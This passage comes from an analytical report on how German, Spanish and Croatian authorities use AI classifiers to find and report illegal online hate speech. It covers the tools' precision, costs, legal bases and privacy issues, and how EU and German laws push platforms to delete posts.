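If the lawyers in Lower Saxony know that the author lives in their state, they send the case to a specialist hate-crime unit of the public prosecutors in Göttingen. Usually they don't know, so an employee transfers the case with one click to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), whose central reporting office for criminal online content identifies the author and passes the case to the police in the right state. Once the police have secured the evidence, the regulators ask for the post to be removed, increasingly by writing to the platform under EU law. Henke said the whole process takes 14 to 28 days if all goes well, and that it used to take months or years. A committee member was not impressed, having seen a video denying German guilt for the Holocaust reach three million views before it disappeared.

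The teacher's photograph goes back into KIVI as an example of a wrong flag. The media authority in North Rhine-Westphalia describes this as the tool learning from its mistakes. This feedback may make the flags more reliable, but staff only send back posts that KIVI has flagged, so they never correct it on posts it missed. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a flag on a lawful post, KIVI learns from that error too.

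The category label may make such mistakes more likely. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, a wrong label led many people to the wrong provision. KIVI's reviewers are trained and can dismiss a flag, but most of KIVI's labels are wrong.

### What the 50% hit rate measures

In its 2022 fact sheet, the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia wrote that its AI tool, KIVI, uncovers hate-crime violations with a hit rate of 50%. It did not define "hit rate", so readers could easily conclude that KIVI finds half of all online hate crime.

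Henke told the Niedersächsischer Landtag that a hit rate of 50% for Holocaust denial means every second find really is a violation, so the hit rate is the tool's precision. The 2022 figure covers only hate crime. Henke put the rate at 22 to 25% across all categories and at about 25% for pornography showing real people. Between mid-2022 and April 2024, KIVI flagged 45,000 potential violations nationwide, and staff confirmed 10,000 of them, or about 22%.

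A post counts as confirmed in these figures if an employee of a media authority judged it to be a violation. A court might disagree, and nobody has published how often courts do. None of the figures include recall.

A precision of 22% is better than the 8% in the worked example of a million posts, probably partly because the keyword list steers the models towards pages where violations are common. Staff also had to look at very little of what KIVI searched. At 10,000 pages a day, it would have made about 6.4 million page visits in the period Henke described, and it flagged something on fewer than one visit in a hundred. These figures are weak evidence of how common illegal posts are, because many of the visits were presumably to the same profiles and a page can hold hundreds of posts.

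### What the tool saves

*Effective media supervision on the net*, an article by the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, claims that KIVI does in a fraction of a second what would take a person days or weeks. That may be true of searching pages, but no authority would have paid people to read 10,000 pages a day. Staff time per confirmed violation, with and without the tool, matters more, but the authorities have not published it.

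Checking the flags doesn't seem to be the main cost. At one minute for each of the 45,000 finds, checking would have taken 750 hours, or about two and a half hours a month for each authority. At 15 minutes per find, it would have taken each authority about 38 hours a month, roughly one employee's working week. The 35,000 unconfirmed flags put little strain on the budget, but they are a problem for the people whose posts officials looked at.

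The labour-intensive work begins after a find is confirmed. In Lower Saxony the number of measures taken against online violations of the youth-protection rules rose elevenfold from 2022 to 2023, and the total for the first quarter of 2024 was already higher than for all of 2023. KIVI was not the only cause, because new procedures with the federal police and the platforms also began in 2023. Henke told the committee that the authority was reaching the limit of what it could process. KIVI seems to have given staff more violations to pursue, which helps enforcement but does not reduce the need for staff.

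The treaty amendment meant to regulate KIVI would also let regulators decline to act where there is little public interest in acting. Such a provision becomes more useful when an automated tool finds more violations than regulators can handle.

*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (Eschricht, 2026) is a list of 23 written questions to the Berlin government about what five years of AI had cost and achieved. Robert Eschricht sits in the Berlin parliament for the right-wing party AfD. The government has no direct authority over the regulator, the Media Authority of Berlin-Brandenburg. It passed the questions to the authority and used its replies in an answer dated 30 January 2026 (parliamentary paper 19/24835).

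The Berlin-Brandenburg authority has used KIVI since 2022 and put the running costs at about 900 euros a month, including tax. All the state media authorities share the financing. Eschricht asked for the development cost, but the Berlin-Brandenburg authority gave no figure. It could not compare staff costs before and after it introduced KIVI, because nobody works only with the tool and the authority doesn't record how employees divide their time. It also had no breakdown of the finds that staff had confirmed, the cases it had forwarded to the police, or the sites and accounts that produced the most flags. The state media authorities maintain the keyword lists jointly and keep them secret so that people can't adjust their posts to avoid them.

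KIVI's running costs of 900 euros a month are low. If an hour of an employee's time costs 45 euros, the tool covers them by saving 20 hours a month. This calculation leaves out the time spent on review and follow-up, and the cost of building and improving the tool. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2026) records that the authority's supervisory commission approved a contract to develop KIVI further.

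The authority says KIVI uses resources efficiently, but without statistics it is unclear whether that is true or how much the tool finds in Berlin. The authority replied that it keeps no list "broken down" in the ways Eschricht had asked for, but it may still have totals. Almost two years earlier, Henke had given confirmation rates by category for the whole country, so somebody can evidently get such numbers from the tool.

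The authorities have a fair reason to keep the keyword list secret, since people change their spelling to get past filters. But nobody outside them can check whether the 1,200 keywords include ordinary political vocabulary. An independent auditor could check this without publishing the list.

Eschricht also asked how people learn that KIVI has processed their data, and the authority pointed to the privacy notice on its website. If KIVI flags a post and an employee dismisses the flag, the person who posted it would therefore have to guess that this had happened before asking about it. Instead of the data-protection impact assessment that EU law requires for risky processing, the authority had carried out a self-audit that it considers equivalent.

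### A legal basis five years late

No law specifically governs KIVI yet. According to the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, the authorities rely on their general power to supervise online media under the youth-protection treaty. The Rundfunkkommission der Länder, the states' joint broadcasting commission, which prepares Germany's media treaties, wanted a more specific rule. It wrote in its *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen an europarechtliche Bestimmungen* that because AI tools affect fundamental rights, the law should set out how regulators may use them. In June 2025 it proposed a new section 109a for the Interstate Media Treaty.

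Section 109a is not in force. The heads of the state governments agreed on a revised text on 25 June 2026 and plan to sign it by January 2027, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The revised text is due to take effect on 1 August 2027, more than five years after all 14 authorities began using KIVI, but it lapses unless all 16 states ratify it by 31 July 2027.

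The revised text allows the authorities to use "technical means" that automatically check text, images, sound and video from broadcasting and online media for possible violations. It then limits what they may do with the data:

- The tool may process personal data, including sensitive data such as political opinions or sexual orientation, as far as this is necessary to assess the content. Searching for a specific person's data is forbidden.
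- When the tool flags something, it may also collect details of the provider, the web address, the date, the location, links and interactions with the post.
- A person must check without delay whether the violation can be confirmed. If not, the authority must delete the personal data at once, and after 30 days at the latest even if nobody has looked at it.
- After a confirmed suspicion, the authority may keep the data for up to six months, or longer if proceedings are under way.

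The 30-day limit prevents people from remaining in the queue indefinitely. It also means that an authority with too few reviewers will lose finds before reviewing them, which gives it a reason to raise the threshold or hire staff.

The ban on searching for a specific person leaves open whether the authorities may keep checking a particular account. KIVI checks profiles repeatedly, and the Berlin-Brandenburg authority told Eschricht that it has added sites and accounts to its searches after complaints. Revisiting listed accounts is not the same as searching for somebody's name, but the difference is small for the person who runs the account. The authorities are supposed to settle such details in a joint statute.

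The *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025) extends automated processing to access-restricted content, whereas the June 2025 draft had allowed it only for publicly accessible personal data. The notes to the treaty, in the English version that the German states sent to the European Commission, explain that this means content behind an age check, a paywall or a user account. Individual communication remains excluded because broadcasting and online media, as the treaty defines them, address an indefinite number of people.

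Private messages between two people are off limits, but paid subscription pages and Telegram channels that anyone can join after registering are not. A closed group of 300 invited people is harder to classify. According to the notes, it depends on whether the group addresses an indefinite number of people, which its size alone doesn't determine.

Under section 109a, online platforms would have to provide an interface for the tool if this is technically and economically reasonable. The authorities want this mainly because Meta, citing data protection, blocks KIVI from Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Christian Krebs, the director of Lower Saxony's authority, told the same committee as Henke that the regulators consider this blocking impermissible because KIVI only opens pages that anyone could see, but does so faster and automatically. He also said the regulators could not win a technical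 race with Meta, which installs a new block whenever they get round the last one. All the figures above therefore leave out some of the largest platforms in Germany.

VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters and media companies, supports the use of AI against hate and violence online. In VAUNET's *Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder zur Anpassung des Medienstaatsvertrags* (2025), its response to the first draft, it nevertheless asked for several changes. The states accepted some of them:

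| Issue | Draft of June 2025 | What VAUNET asked for | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broadcasting and online media | Leave out broadcasters and journalistic sites | Broadcasting and online media |
| Human review | A person must check the data | Only people may decide whether there is a violation | A person must check whether the violation can be confirmed |
| Outside AI services | No specific rule | Only the authorities' own systems | Models must be suitable and regularly validated |
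| Disclosure | No specific rule | Explain how far the tool influenced the decision | Tell the provider concerned that the authority used a tool, and publish a yearly report |
| Interfaces | All online media | Only services with mainly non-journalistic, high-risk content | Online platforms |

VAUNET objected mainly to the scope. It argued that licensed broadcasters and professional news sites are not where hate speech and violence come from, and that the commission had itself justified the section by the flood of content on the internet. This is a reasonable point, but the states did not adopt it. One argument against an exemption is that somebody would have to decide which sites count as professional journalism, and extremist sites often present themselves as news. Exempting only licensed broadcasters would avoid most of that difficulty.

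VAUNET worried that if a regulator uploaded a programme to an outside AI service, the copyrighted material could be used to train a commercial model. The June 2026 text would not prevent an authority from using such a service. A regulator that replaced KIVI's models with a commercial language model would need to validate the new model, but the public might learn of the change only through the yearly report.

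On human review, VAUNET had pointed out that a rule about checking "data" did not clearly forbid a machine from deciding that a post was illegal. The new wording is better on this point, but it omits the first draft's explicit statement that purely automated processing was inadmissible.

The section would also change how authorities train KIVI. They could use anonymised data, but could use personal data only under exceptions, for instance where the data are necessary to assess the content and pseudonyms would not work. In most cases, an employee would have to remove whatever identified the teacher before returning the teacher's photograph to the tool.

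### Police and domestic intelligence

Most of the dispute in 2026 has been about who else receives KIVI's results. On 3 August, Markus Wagner, an AfD member of the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the state government about transfers to the domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, which observes extremist groups but does not prosecute crimes. His question, *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner 2026), also includes the media authorities' most recent total of about 130,840 potential violations. If staff still confirmed 22 to 25% of the flags, around 30,000 of these would be confirmed violations.

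The evidence for the transfers is limited, although the title of the question presents them as fact. Wagner relied on the website Apollo News, which was summarising a report in the newspaper *Die Welt*. That report cited an unnamed informant, who claimed that the authorities passed on results "under the table" and without an explicit legal basis. The authorities' joint working group did not expressly deny the claim and replied that it worked formally with the institutions its legal task required.

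Several state governments confirmed on the record that media regulators and intelligence officers are in contact. Bavaria said they exchange information when there is occasion for it, Baden-Württemberg described a regular and close exchange, and Hamburg named a network against right-wing extremism to which both belong. Other states denied any cooperation or refused to answer, citing secrecy. The confirmed contacts could just as well concern general trends, so they don't show whether KIVI's finds are exchanged. The Berlin-Brandenburg authority told Eschricht that no authorities other than the media regulators have access to the system, but an employee could still send a find by email.

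Wagner asked the government for the legal basis of any transfers, the kinds of personal data involved, and the number of suspected cases that led to investigations, charges or convictions, or turned out to be unfounded. The figures on case outcomes would be the most useful for judging KIVI, because they could be used to check the staff's confirmations against what prosecutors and courts decided.

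Section 109a would allow regulators to forward personal data to other authorities only if they suspect certain crimes and the data are needed to investigate and prosecute them. It would forbid other uses. Intelligence services do not prosecute crimes, so a transfer to one seems unlikely to qualify.

The system openly includes referrals to the police, and these affect people who would not think of themselves as criminals. In Berlin, people who had posted adult content received letters from the police. Adults in Germany may make pornography and show it to other adults, but distributing it online without keeping minors out is illegal. Someone who posts explicit videos of themselves on an ordinary social network can therefore break the law without harming or insulting anybody. A correct flag can lead to such a letter, so greater accuracy would produce more of them. The authority has no breakdown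 of the cases it has forwarded, so it is impossible to tell how many of these letters began with KIVI and how many with a complaint.

### The federal police reporting office

The BKA's reporting office received 36,015 reports between January 2024 and mid-2025, but not all of them came from KIVI. Henke told the Niedersächsischer Landtag that the office also receives cases from networks such as REspect! and Hessen gegen Hetze, where members of the public report posts they have seen.

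Lower Saxony's regulator sent the office just over 300 items in the eleven months to April 2024. If all 14 regulators had reported at that rate, they would have sent about 6,900 items in eighteen months, roughly a fifth of the BKA's total for a period of that length. The real share could be well above or below that, because the states differ in size and reporting may have grown. Some of the regulators' reports will have started with a complaint from the public rather than a KIVI flag.

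The distinction matters most for insults to politicians, which draw much of the criticism of the reporting office. Section 188 of the Criminal Code sets higher penalties for insulting politicians in a way that could seriously hamper their public work, and prosecutors can act without a complaint from the victim if they see a special public interest. Supporters point to local councillors who face campaigns of abuse, while critics object that the police end up protecting powerful people from ridicule. These cases are more likely to come from the hotlines, where people report posts that offend them, than from KIVI, because insult was not among the main categories Henke listed.

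The complaint that enforcement is politically one-sided does apply to KIVI. Both sets of parliamentary questions came from the AfD. A lopsided result alone would not prove bias, because the tool looks for Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial, which people on the far right post more than others do. But the choice of keywords could add bias. The yearly reports required by section 109a could help detect it if the authorities published the numbers of confirmed and dismissed flags for each category. If the keywords flagged too many legal posts from one political camp, reviewers would probably dismiss a high share of those flags, unless they shared the same bias. These figures would not reveal which keywords were missing from the list.

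## Spain and Croatia: counting hate speech and reporting it to prosecutors

Spain's government uses a text classifier mainly to count racist posts and check whether platforms remove them. Croatian media report that a system launched there in August 2026 prepares reports to the State Attorney's Office, the country's public prosecutors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a post in which someone has copied a threat they received to show what people send them. The mistake would probably add one to a monthly total in Spain, but in Croatia it could produce a criminal report about the victim of the threat.

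### How FARO finds and sorts posts

The Spanish system belongs to the Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia (OBERAXE), an office of the Ministry of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration. According to OBERAXE's *Nota metodológica del Sistema FARO* (2025), the office began tracking hatred of Asian people in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, then moved to daily monitoring of racist, anti-Muslim, antisemitic and anti-Roma posts. In October 2024 the football league LaLiga agreed to give the ministry MOOD, a tool that LALIGA (2023) had presented a year earlier as a way to track racist and violent comments about sport. The company Séntisis Intelligence adapted MOOD, and OBERAXE launched the adapted version as FARO in March 2025.

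FARO searches public posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Unlike KIVI, it accesses them through the platforms' official interfaces or authorised providers. Each search combines keywords with the operators AND, OR and NOT, or follows particular channels and profiles. Staff also check the networks every day and add new slang, coded terms and accounts to the searches.

A model then classifies the search results. It combines machine learning with more than 100,000 rules about Spanish wording. Its 100-odd categories cover the group under attack, the event that prompted the post, the kind of attack, the tone, and whether the targets are men or women. The model works mainly on text, so it will miss most racism in pictures or video.

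FARO sorts posts into two layers. The narrow layer holds posts that directly attack people for their origin or religion and may be illegal or break a platform's rules. The wider layer holds posts that OBERAXE considers intolerant but lawful, including support for anti-immigration policies that it believes violate human rights. A call to shoot Moroccan migrants would belong in the narrow layer. A call to turn back every migrant boat, with no threat to anyone, might fall in the wider one.

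OBERAXE publishes the sum of both layers as "detected messages". This total would include lawful political opinion even if the classifier were perfect, so anyone who reads it as a count of illegal posts will overestimate how many there are.

### What staff check and what platforms remove

Staff check a monthly sample from the narrow layer. For 2025 OBERAXE planned to review 3,500 posts, or about 290 a month, compared with the 2,871 it reported to platforms in 2024. One team member analyses each post and a supervisor checks the analysis. Their decisions also serve as training data for FARO.

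If a post in the sample meets the conditions, OBERAXE first asks the platform to remove it as an ordinary user would. If the post is still online a week later, OBERAXE reports it again through a priority channel that platforms keep for expert organisations. Staff record what happened in ALERTODIO, an application designed by the Polytechnic University of Valencia, according to *España acogerá la primera cumbre internacional sobre discurso de odio* from Spain's Ministry of Inclusion.

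Since 2023 OBERAXE has also sent complaints about possible hate crimes to specialist prosecutors, so Spain's monitoring can have consequences for individuals too. The methodology note gives no number for these complaints, but any that come from the sample will have had two readers before they reach a prosecutor.

Platforms removed 62% of the posts reported in March 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Inclusion's *Las plataformas ya retiran de las redes sociales el 62%* (2026). In December 2025, the figure was slightly above 62%, and TikTok had the highest rate, at 86%, according to the ministry's *La monitorización del OBERAXE logra con las plataformas un nuevo hito* (2026).

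OBERAXE counts posts deleted by their authors as removed, and its published total of removed messages includes posts that platforms left online but made harder to find. The removal rate also does not measure FARO's precision, since a platform may leave a post up because it is lawful or because nobody at the company looked at it.

The December rate was 11 points higher than November's. With about 290 posts a month, chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large. A change in the mix of posts could, because a larger share of TikTok posts would raise the overall rate even if no platform behaved differently.

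### What errors do to a monthly total

The methodology note contains no error rates for FARO. It is tempting to think that this matters little for a statistic, because a constant error cancels out when one month is compared with another. That is only partly true. The number of posts a classifier counts in a month is:

count = (recall × hateful posts) + (false-positive rate × other posts)

In the table, a normal month has a million posts, 1,000 of them hateful, as in the earlier worked example, and recall is 90% throughout.

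| Month | Hateful posts | Other posts | False-positive rate | Count | Change from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1% | 10,890 | |
| Hateful posts double | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1% | 11,780 | +8% |
| Classifier errs slightly more | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1.2% | 12,888 | +18% |
| Other posts on the subject double | 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 1% | 20,880 | +92% |

If the classifier's error rates stay constant, the count rises when hate speech rises. But a doubling of hate speech raises the count by only 8%, because most of the posts are counted by mistake. A small change in the error rates, or a month with more arguments about migration, moves the count by more than that. FARO's keyword searches probably return a higher share of hateful posts than one in a thousand, which would make the distortion smaller.

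Classifiers' errors change with events. The Spanish word *mono* means both "monkey", a common insult against Black footballers, and "cute". If fans shout it at a player, thousands of people will quote the word the next day to condemn them, and classifiers often mistake such quotations for abuse. The Ministry of Inclusion reported in May 2026 that sport accounted for 16% of the hate speech analysed, nine percentage points more than in the previous quarter. Abuse may well have increased by that much, but the data on triggering events come from the automated monitor, so more quotation or a few new football keywords could have contributed to the rise.

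OBERAXE could correct for much of this with work it already does. If the sample is random, reading 290 posts measures the precision of the narrow layer to within about five or six percentage points. The office could multiply each month's count by that month's precision and publish both. It would still not know how many posts FARO missed, and the sample gives no information about the wider layer. OBERAXE (2026) tells readers of its July bulletin to interpret the data with caution.

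The ministry was less cautious when it announced that OBERAXE had reported 28,978 messages in December 2025, the lowest monthly figure of the year. It took the fall as proof that its working group with the platforms was effective, but the count could equally have fallen because people argued less about migration, the searches changed or a platform restricted its interface.

The figure is also puzzling because OBERAXE had planned to report only 3,500 posts in the whole year. It seems more likely that 28,978 is the number of messages FARO detected. If so, and if the sample was as large as planned, staff read about one in a hundred of them.

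### HODIO and the ranking of platforms

On 11 March 2026 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced another tool, HODIO, short for "footprint of hate and polarisation". Sánchez compared it to environmental monitoring. The Spanish Eye's *Pedro Sanchez unveils plan to track hate and polarisation online* (2026) reports that OBERAXE will run it, and that the evidence it gathers could later support sanctions against platforms that fail to control hate speech. TrendWatching's *Spain launches a tool to measure the 'hate footprint'* reports that HODIO covers the same five networks as FARO and that its data will be used to rank them publicly.

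HODIO therefore seems to add the ranking and a measure of how far hateful posts spread to what FARO does. It also seems to add a study of how platforms' algorithms amplify polarising messages, according to Spain in English's *Spain to launch system tracking hate speech and polarisation on social media* (2026). Williamson's *Spain launches HODIO to monitor online hate and polarisation* cites El País as reporting that HODIO combines academic analysis with expert review.

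By these accounts, HODIO tracks platforms, its results describe companies, and any sanctions would fall on those companies. FARO's published variables likewise concern the posts, the people attacked or the platform's response, and none concerns the author. But OBERAXE cannot measure a platform without processing what individuals write, and FARO already follows selected profiles. The methodology note sets no limit on how long the office may keep a post or an account name, and it is unclear what HODIO will store.

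OBERAXE has said that FARO's searches depend on what each platform's interface allows, so the share of messages it detects differs from one network to another. In the ranking, a platform that restricts its interface would therefore appear to have less hate speech than one that opens it to researchers. A fair ranking would need comparable random samples from all five platforms, or at least an estimate of how much FARO misses on each.

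Critics object to the project itself. The European Conservative's *Spain Introduces HODIO To Monitor Social Media Content* raises the prospect of political control over public debate. FIRE, an American free-speech group, published a commentary headlined "Spain's new AI 'hate' tracker raises familiar risks for online speech", which quasi (2026) linked to on social media.

In the post announcing HODIO, Sánchez argued that the tool would expose hatred and hold to account those who fail to act. This addresses the fear that the state is targeting individual users, but not the question of who decides what counts as hate or polarisation. OBERAXE asks platforms to remove only posts in the narrower of the two layers, which is a good reply to the charge that it suppresses lawful opinion. However, if the ranking used the combined total for both layers, a platform could improve its position by deleting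 lawful posts.

The Spanish government also argues that it needs the data for policy. In the Ministry of Inclusion's *El Oberaxe incorpora la inteligencia artificial para combatir el discurso de odio* (2025), Pilar Cancela, the secretary of state for migration, said that FARO provides deep knowledge of racism in Spain and makes specific measures against it possible. Knowing which groups people attack, and after which events, is probably useful for designing such measures, and a rough count may be good enough.

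### Croatia: reports to the State Attorney's Office

The evidence for the Croatian system comes from press accounts. Monitor.hr's *Lansiran AI sustav za automatsku prijavu govora mržnje DORH-u*, a short news item, describes permanent digital infrastructure that scans publicly available content, recognises extremist messages in real time and analyses how they spread. According to the headline, the system automatically reports hate speech to the State Attorney's Office (DORH). It is unclear who built, funded and runs the system, or whether a person checks each report.

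The legal requirements depend on who runs the detection system. A private organisation's reports resemble the complaints that any citizen can make, but a ministry or police force that runs the system is searching residents' posts for crimes and needs a legal basis. EU law on police data also forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person, unless national law permits them and guarantees safeguards such as human intervention. A system would probably satisfy that rule if a prosecutor read each report before acting on it. A system whose reports led straight to entries in a police file would be harder to defend.

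"Automatic reporting" could also mean two different things. A program might draft a report for an employee to read, correct and sign, much as staff in Germany confirm KIVI's finds before a case goes to the police, or it might send the report itself. Croatia already has human review at the website dostajemrznje.org, where the public has been able to report hate speech since 2016. Its administrators verify the source before they submit anything to the authorities, according to the Human Rights House Foundation.

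Without such a check, prosecutors would have to sort out the errors, and Croatia's caseload is small. It recorded 79 hate crimes in the first nine months of 2026, according to HRT's *U Hrvatskoj 79 djela zločina iz mržnje, četiri više nego lani* (2026), and two-thirds of offences of public incitement to violence and hatred take place online. Ten automated reports a day would come to about 2,700 over the same period, and if half were wrong, prosecutors would have to dismiss about 1,350.

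The reports could also distort the statistics. The 79 hate crimes already exceed the 75 recorded in all of 2025. If automated reports lead the police to record more offences, the total for 2027 will rise even if people post no more hatred than before, and a minister could cite the increase as a reason for more monitoring.

*Izazovi u procesuiranju i sankcioniranju govora mržnje* (Maršavelski, Munivrana and Sučić, 2024) examines Croatian hate-speech cases from 2016 to 2021, some of them criminal and others misdemeanours. To pick the right procedure, a program that reports to prosecutors therefore has to separate crimes from misdemeanours as well as from lawful speech. The German tests suggest that such legal distinctions are hard for classifiers.

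It is unclear what the State Attorney's Office thinks of the system. In an article on AI in prosecutors' work generally, Ivan Glavić, a deputy State Attorney General, and Vidaković conclude that the principles of Croatian criminal procedure are compatible with EU requirements on AI, but that existing law needs additions. Their conclusion supports legislating before prosecutors rely on such tools, but it does not make this system unlawful.

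A criminal report can have quick consequences. In September 2026 police in the Šibenik area arrested a 43-year-old man over a social media post, on suspicion of disparaging the national coat of arms and inciting violence on national grounds, according to Jutarnji list's *Policija zbog objave na društvenim mrežama uhitila 43-godišnjaka* (2026). Nothing indicates that the new system was involved. But if a program wrongly reported someone who had copied out a threat, they might have to explain the post to the police before anyone noticed the mistake. The post could also be removed, because the State Attorney's Office is among the Croatian bodies that issue orders against illegal online content, according to SafeJournalists' *HAKOM is already implementing the EU act*.

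The Croatian objections concern public-sector AI more broadly. The civil-society organisation Gong surveyed 78 public bodies and found that 50 use or test AI, according to tportal's *MUP koristi rizični biometrijski sustav, ali kriju važne detalje* (2026). The article's headline accuses the interior ministry of using a risky biometric system without rules or oversight. Croatia's Ombudswoman has recommended that the economy ministry set up a register of public-sector AI systems. If a public body runs the hate-speech system, its entry could name the operator and supplier and state whether a person approves each report.

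## Germany, the European Union and Britain: laws that lead platforms to filter

The German regulators who use KIVI and the Spanish office that runs FARO search for posts themselves and then ask platforms to remove them. A government can also have speech filtered without running any software, by fining platforms that leave illegal posts up. The platforms then search with their own classifiers, on a far larger scale than any authority does. Google removed 853 million YouTube comments worldwide in the first quarter of 2023, and software was the first to flag 99.4% of them, according to *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States.

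### Why deleting can be the cheaper mistake

Suppose a user reports a post, and the platform's staff think there is a 5% chance that a court would find it illegal. If they leave it up and it is illegal, it could contribute to a fine. If they delete it and it is lawful, they annoy the author, who may post less. Call the cost of the first mistake F, the cost of the second L, and the probability that the post is illegal p. Deleting is cheaper than leaving the post up whenever:

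p > L / (F + L)

If F is 1,000 euros and L is 10 euros, the platform saves money by deleting every post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal. It would delete the reported post, although 19 out of 20 such posts are lawful. If both mistakes cost the same, it would delete only posts that were more likely to be illegal than lawful.

Careful reading would avoid many mistakes of both kinds, but it also costs money. If a lawyer costs 45 euros an hour, spending 15 minutes on the post costs about 11 euros. Deleting the post unread costs less, 9.50 euros on average, because it carries a 95% chance of losing 10 euros. A short deadline and millions of reports make careful reading even harder. The platform can also run a classifier with a low threshold, which removes doubtful posts before anyone complains.

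These amounts are invented, and real platforms have reasons to keep posts up, since arguments hold users' attention, which sells advertising. Legislators can also lower F by fining only repeated failures, and raise L by giving authors a right to appeal.

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017. From January 2018 it applied in full to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. When someone reported a post, the network had to remove it within 24 hours if it was obviously illegal, and generally within seven days if it was illegal but less clearly so. The Act referred to about twenty existing offences, including incitement to hatred, insult and the use of banned symbols, and created no new ones. Fines could reach 50 million euros.

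Under the Act, a network risked no fine for removing a lawful post. But F was smaller than the maximum fine suggests, because the authorities could punish only systemic failures, and the best-known fines were for breaches of procedure. The Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros in 2019 for reporting too few of the complaints it received, and Telegram about five million in 2022, largely because it had no proper channel for complaints. In 2021 an amendment raised L a little by requiring networks to reconsider a decision when an affected user objected.

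The networks' own figures don't suggest that they deleted content whenever they were in doubt. The Future of Free Speech reports that in the first half of 2023 Facebook received 124,597 complaints under the Act and removed or blocked content in 13.1% of cases, while YouTube received 193,131 and did so in about 16%. Networks that deleted so readily would probably have upheld more than one complaint in six, unless most complaints were frivolous.

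The federal government evaluated the Act in 2020, drawing on a legal study by Martin Eifert of Humboldt University, and found no clear evidence of over-blocking. But the evidence was weak, because the networks' reports counted the reported posts they removed, and nobody outside the companies could read a sample of those posts to see how many were lawful. In 2021 Marc Liesching and colleagues in Leipzig published a more critical evaluation. They found that networks checked complaints against their own community standards first and decided most of them on that basis, so they seldom considered German law.

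### Notices, removal orders and trusted flaggers in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation, has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since 17 February 2024. Germany repealed nearly all of the NetzDG in May 2024. Under the DSA, governments may not require a platform to monitor everything its users post or to search for illegal activity. The EU has had this ban since 2000. A platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it learns of the post, and it must then act quickly. It keeps this protection if it filters voluntarily.

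Platforms still face pressure to filter despite the ban. The largest ones have to assess and reduce the risk that illegal content spreads on their services, and classifiers are an obvious way to do it. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, with up to 1% for obstructing an investigation (Piovano, Vescovo and Poncibò, *Automating DSA Enforcement*, 2025). For a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros, 6% is 120 times the German maximum fine.

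In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (2025), Natalie Alkiviadou, a fellow of The Future of Free Speech, blames tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI for the removal of lawful speech under both the German Act and the DSA. The complaint about deadlines fits the German Act better, because the DSA sets no fixed deadline for ordinary reports and only requires timely decisions. The DSA also makes deleting lawful posts more burdensome. The platform must give the author a reason and may not leave an appeal entirely to software, and the author can take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission can fine a large platform that neglects these duties.

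Piovano and colleagues propose automating some of this supervision. Their program would copy platforms' public pages and check the wording against the DSA's transparency rules, for example on how users can report illegal content. Regulators would be searching what companies publish, which raises far fewer privacy problems than searching what users write.

Terrorist content has a much shorter deadline. Macdonald and colleagues explain that, under a separate EU regulation, a hosting service must remove it within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. An official has already judged the post, so the platform does not have to guess whether it is illegal, and the deadline mainly forces it to have someone on call at night. Authorities can also require services exposed to terrorist content to take protective measures, but the services choose which ones. They cannot be required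 to use automated tools, though a large service would struggle without them.

The DSA also introduced trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms have to handle first. A regulator in each country appoints them for their expertise. Two German reporting centres had this status when Euronews published Riffler and McCabe's article *German politicians and lawyers worry 'trusted flaggers' of online hate may curb* in 2025. One of them, REspect!, gets 95% of its funding from the government and also sends reports to the federal police reporting office, which the DSA doesn't require.

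The lawyer Ralf Höcker told Riffler and McCabe that such organisations decide in practice what is legal, and called this state censorship. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, replied that the flaggers only report posts and the platform decides. Marvi is formally right, but a report from an appointed expert gives the platform knowledge of the post, which can make it liable, and raises its estimate of p. In the example above, the platform deletes a post when p is 1%, and most reports from a trusted flagger would raise the estimate above that.

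Friedrich Pürner, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the German regulator had checked the flaggers' independence from platforms but not from the state. The DSA requires only independence from platforms, so his objection is to the law rather than the regulator. One check on flaggers is the yearly report they must publish, which lists how many notices they sent and what the platforms did. If platforms removed almost everything, a lawyer would still have to read a sample of the notices to tell whether the flaggers were accurate or the platforms were deferring to them.

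### Which comments disappear

In June and July 2023, The Future of Free Speech measured how many comments disappear from public pages, which complaint figures do not measure. Its researchers followed ten Facebook pages and ten YouTube channels of large news media and national politicians in each of Germany, France and Sweden, for two weeks per country. Every eight to ten minutes, a program copied the comments under posts less than 48 hours old, and the researchers counted a comment as deleted if it later disappeared. They counted 43,497 of 1,276,731 comments (3.4%) as deleted.

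Legal experts then judged which deleted comments broke their country's law on expression. They read random samples of 1,000 comments per platform in Germany and France, and all the deleted comments in Sweden, just over 800 per platform. Native speakers sorted the lawful ones into spam, incomprehensible comments, legal hate speech, other derogatory speech, and general expressions of opinion.

| Sample | Share of comments deleted | Illegal, among the deleted | General opinion, among the deleted |
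|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 1.1% | 81% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 7.9% | about 57% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 12.5% | about 67% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 5.4% | about 57% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 5.4% | about 67% |

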